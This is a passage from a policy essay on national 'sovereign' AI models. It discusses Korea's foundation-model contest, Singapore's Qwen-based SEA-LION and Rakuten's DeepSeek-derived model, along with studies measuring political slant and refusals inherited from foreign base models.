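However, this defends only the part of Kratsios's sentence about security. The phrase about neutrality and truth repeats the standard President Trump set for federal AI purchases in July 2025. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026) summarises that order as keeping the government from using models with "ideological biases or social agendas". The administration issued the order because it thought AI models had such biases, but nine months later NSTM-4 credited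 American models with mechanisms that ensure neutrality. China also claims to defend the truth, with rules that ban "false and harmful information". Each government treats its own standard as neutral and the other's as ideology.

Scholars at Fudan University call the American position a double standard. They cite Alpaca and Vicuna, two early models that American university researchers trained on answers from GPT models or conversations with them, and say that the same practice is called "theft" when Chinese companies adopt it. They also read the memorandum's promise of worldwide access to American AI as an offer on American terms.

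A state's claim over a model's values is weakest where both sides have lawful access to the model. Suppose a Beijing laboratory downloads GPT-OSS, OpenAI's open-weight model, and trains it to give the official position on Taiwan. The licence allows this, and it is roughly what Perplexity did to R1, a Chinese model. Many people would say that Perplexity made R1 more truthful and the laboratory made GPT-OSS less so. Even if they are right about the answers, that gives Washington no right to forbid the change. American complaints about fraud, breach of contract or danger to third parties still have force, regardless of whose ideology the model had.

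### South Korea's test of a home-made model

Supporters of national models often promise that the models will embody a nation's character. In *Assessing Socio-Cultural Alignment and Technical Safety of Sovereign LLMs*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2025) quote Nvidia's head, Jensen Huang, as saying that sovereign AI "codifies your culture, your society's intelligence, your common sense, your history". Nvidia sells the chips that such projects need. Chae and colleagues also found no generally accepted definition of a sovereign model, so each country decides for itself how much foreign material to allow.

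In June 2025 South Korea's government announced a contest to build a model that Korean organisations could train, change and run without depending on a foreign laboratory. It chose five teams, gave them computing power and data, and planned to narrow them to two by the end of 2026. According to the Korean news site Digital Today, the science ministry stressed that fine-tuning a foreign model would not count.

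The Korea Times' *Naver Cloud, NC AI cut from national AI foundation model race* (2026) reports the first eliminations, in January. NC AI finished last. Naver Cloud lost its place because its model used image and audio encoders from Alibaba's Qwen family. An encoder is a separate network that turns images or sound into numbers the main language model can process.

Vice minister Ryu Je-myung explained the decision at a briefing translated in Inven Global's *LG AI Tops Korea’s Sovereign AI Project*. A team must start from fresh weights and train them itself, and Naver had used the Qwen encoders' weights unchanged. Ryu said the government encouraged using open-source work but not "free-riding on someone else's training experience". Naver replied that it had its own encoders and could swap them in. It had some reason to feel aggrieved. Kan and colleagues say the government did not clarify its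 rules on foreign components until the teams had submitted their models.

Two teams survived similar accusations. The head of a start-up claimed that Upstage's model came from Zhipu's GLM-4.5-Air, but apologised after Upstage defended the model in a public verification. SK Telecom said that its model resembled one of DeepSeek's only in the code used to run it.

The rule on weights is a poor test of a model's values. An encoder identifies what is in a picture, and Naver's own language model still generated the answers, so Qwen's politics probably had little influence on them. A team could also start from random weights, train them on millions of answers from Qwen or GPT, and satisfy the requirement as Ryu described it, yet the model could still pick up foreign opinions from that text. The government's choice of data probably matters more for values. Kan and colleagues report that the government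 spent about $45 million on data in the first round, mostly on material such as Korean books, news articles and broadcasts.

The scoring did not obviously measure values either. Benchmarks counted for 40%, expert review for 35% and user testing for 25%. The experts graded areas such as development strategy and future plans. In August the government eliminated Motif, a start-up with fewer than 30 people, although its model had the best benchmark scores. Some reviewers reportedly feared that foreign investors would take Motif's technology abroad.

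The contest also covers only a few of the country's models. *Chinese AI powers half of Korea's new models* (Moon, 2026) reports a study that found South Korean developers had built nearly half of the models they released this year on Chinese technology, overwhelmingly Alibaba's.

### Singapore's SEA-LION

Singapore builds openly on foreign models. Its state-funded SEA-LION project aims to serve Southeast Asian languages, and Computer Weekly describes earlier versions as a "sovereign capability" that would keep the region's data from being a footnote in American models. TechNode (2025) reported in November that the project had moved from Meta's models to Alibaba's Qwen3-32B. Alibaba had trained that model on 36 trillion tokens and added 100 billion tokens of Southeast Asian text for SEA-LION, about 0.3% of the original amount. Later training can change a model's behaviour a great deal even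 when it uses far less data, but most of the model's knowledge came from Alibaba's initial training data.

The next version uses Qwen as both its starting point and its teacher. According to AI Singapore's *Qwen-SEA-LION-v4.5-27B-IT*, the team started from Alibaba's Qwen3.6-27B, trained it on a Southeast Asian dataset to match the probabilities of a much larger Qwen model, and then merged models by combining their weights. The local dataset determined the subjects and languages covered in this training, but the student learned which words to prefer from a Chinese teacher. If the teacher has a political slant, this method could reinforce it. In Tang and colleagues' experiments, matching full probabilities usually passed on preferences, even between different models.

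Nobody appears to have published a measurement of SEA-LION's political slant. AI Singapore tested the model on translation, reasoning, toxicity, cultural knowledge and instruction following, but lists no political test. It also warns that it has not aligned the model for safety and that developers should do so. CBS News' *Some topics are off limits inside popular Chinese-made free AI, researchers find* reports that Qwen "has no memory of Tiananmen Square", but SEA-LION's further training may have changed that.

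For this region, questions about the South China Sea would be more revealing. Vietnam, the Philippines and Malaysia all dispute China's claims there, and SEA-LION's languages include Vietnamese, Filipino and Malay. China Media Project (2025) found that DeepSeek's R1 used to describe these disputes in detail, but the May 2025 version said less and defended China's position much more firmly. A model distilled from the newer version could learn that position without its developers choosing it. SEA-LION uses Qwen rather than DeepSeek, so this finding is a reason to test SEA-LION, not evidence of how it would answer.

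### Rakuten AI 3.0

The Japanese company Rakuten said much less about what it had reused. In March 2026, Rakuten (2026) announced Rakuten AI 3.0 as Japan's largest high-performance model, developed as part of GENIAC, a programme backed by the economy ministry. On the model's download page, Rakuten (2026) credits "the best from the open-source community" and its own Japanese and English data, but does not name DeepSeek.

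Developers soon found DeepSeek's name in the configuration file of Rakuten's model, which gives the model's type as "deepseek_v3". The Taiwanese technology site KOCPC reports that the number of layers and other settings match DeepSeek-V3 exactly, and calls Rakuten's model a repackaged version of it. The file proves that the two models have the same design, but not how far Rakuten's training changed the weights, which could be measured by comparing them directly. Rakuten also drew criticism for leaving out DeepSeek's MIT licence file, and later added a notice. The MIT licence lets anyone change a model and requires little more than keeping the licence notice.

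Rakuten says its training gave the model a better grasp of Japanese language and culture. It has published no political test of the model, so it is unclear whether the model, which was meant to strengthen Japanese AI, has inherited DeepSeek-V3's constraints. Perplexity found far more censorship in its test of V3 than Naseh and colleagues did in theirs, so it is also unclear how much there was to inherit.

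### Measurements of the remaining slant

The best evidence on this kind of model also comes from Japan. In *Exporting Ideologies via AI?*, Ito and Takaguchi (2025) tested 17 Chinese models, four Llama models and four models that Japanese companies made from Qwen. They asked each one 300 questions in Chinese about the political system, national security and separatism. The questions came from a safety-testing set that Fudan University and a Chinese standards institute published. They searched the answers for phrases such as "I cannot answer" and "As an AI language model".

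The Chinese models refused or hedged in 40.7% of their answers on average, the Japanese models in 11.7% and the Llama models in 5.8%. The Japanese models varied widely. Two never refused or hedged, one did so in 11% of its answers and one in 35.7%. One of the last two also called Taiwan "an inseparable part of China".

The developers had trained all four models further on Japanese text, so this training alone does not explain why the politics largely disappeared from two models and survived in the other two. Ito and Takaguchi doubt that fine-tuning can completely remove a base model's political characteristics. They also note that some Japanese models built on Chinese ones are registered in GENIAC as "domestic base models", and urge caution about the label.

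The percentages are a rough guide. Many of the questions ask for help with deception, such as using false information to win support for Uyghur independence, and a model with ordinary safety training might refuse them too. One Llama 2 model refused 21.3% of the questions. A search for set phrases also misses fluent answers that repeat the official position. Because the questions were in Chinese, the results may overstate what Japanese customers see in their own language.

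Training a model domestically does not guarantee that it will answer questions about the country well, either. Chae and colleagues tested models on questions from sources such as school, civil service and naturalisation exams. On the Korean questions, GPT-4o scored 87.6% and HyperClovaX, made by the Korean company Naver, scored 71.7%. GPT-4o beat a Thai model on Thai questions by almost 27 points. The Chinese questions were an exception, as Alibaba's Qwen2-72B scored 85.3% and GPT-4o 81.7%. These exams measure knowledge rather than values, and a model can answer questions about a country's customs accurately without reflecting its politics. But Chae and colleagues also cite research that found Western biases in models trained only on Arabic text.

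Whether models reflect their makers' politics depends partly on the test. Buyl and colleagues found that Chinese and American models described political figures in clearly different ways. But models from many developers give similar answers on standard political questionnaires. *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice* (2026) cites a study that placed 96.3% of models in the same left-libertarian quarter of one such test. A national model could therefore look distinctive on questions about its own government but much like other models on taxes or abortion.

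The stronger case for national models is control of access. Kan and colleagues argue that only a country that pretrains its own model and runs it on its own chips is safe from foreign decisions. They point to the American order that cut foreigners off from Claude Fable 5 in June, and to the risk that Chinese companies will stop releasing open weights. They put the total computing cost of Motif's latest model at about $15 million, which most large countries could afford. The Fudan scholars also want countries to become more self-reliant in computing power, data and models. These arguments could be right even if the models had no distinctively national values, because they concern who can withdraw a model.

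### Judging a model by its behaviour

A government that cares about a model's values could ignore the model's origin and test its answers where people use it. China's safety standard already works largely this way. The government could put the same questions to a model trained from scratch in Seoul, a Qwen derivative in Singapore and Claude, and nobody would have to prove which model was distilled from which. A test would also have distinguished the two Japanese models that no longer refused from the two that still did.

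Such tests have to cover the languages people use. *Geopolitical Divisions Across Languages in Large Language Models* (2026) found that the balance of three models' answers about the war in Ukraine changed with the language of the question, in ways that resembled public opinion and votes at the United Nations. *Language Non-Invariance in the Ideological Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) gave a political questionnaire to five models in English, Spanish and French. In Spanish or French, four or five of the ten pairs of models changed order compared with English, so a regulator could find Qwen to the left of Mistral in one language and to its right in another. Some of the reversals were between models with close scores, so they may mean little.

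Someone also has to decide which answers are acceptable, and Washington and Beijing disagree about that. Publishing the questions and full answers, rather than a single score for neutrality, would at least let people in each country judge the answers for themselves. Results also go out of date, as R1's changed answers about the South China Sea show.

The number of models is another obstacle. Fudan's scholars count more than 113,000 derivatives of Qwen. Asking each 300 questions in SEA-LION's seven regional languages would produce about 237 million answers to grade, and every new round of fine-tuning could change the results. A government would have to focus on the most widely used models and on sensitive settings such as schools and public offices.

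Tests are least effective when a model runs privately. A company can download Kimi, train it further and run it on its own servers to summarise news or screen job applicants, and no regulator will see the final version. Liu and colleagues observe that researchers can find and count deleted social media posts, but only the person who asked the question sees a model's refusal. A government can require a bank or a hospital to test its models and keep records, but it has no practical way to require the same of someone who runs a model on a laptop at home.
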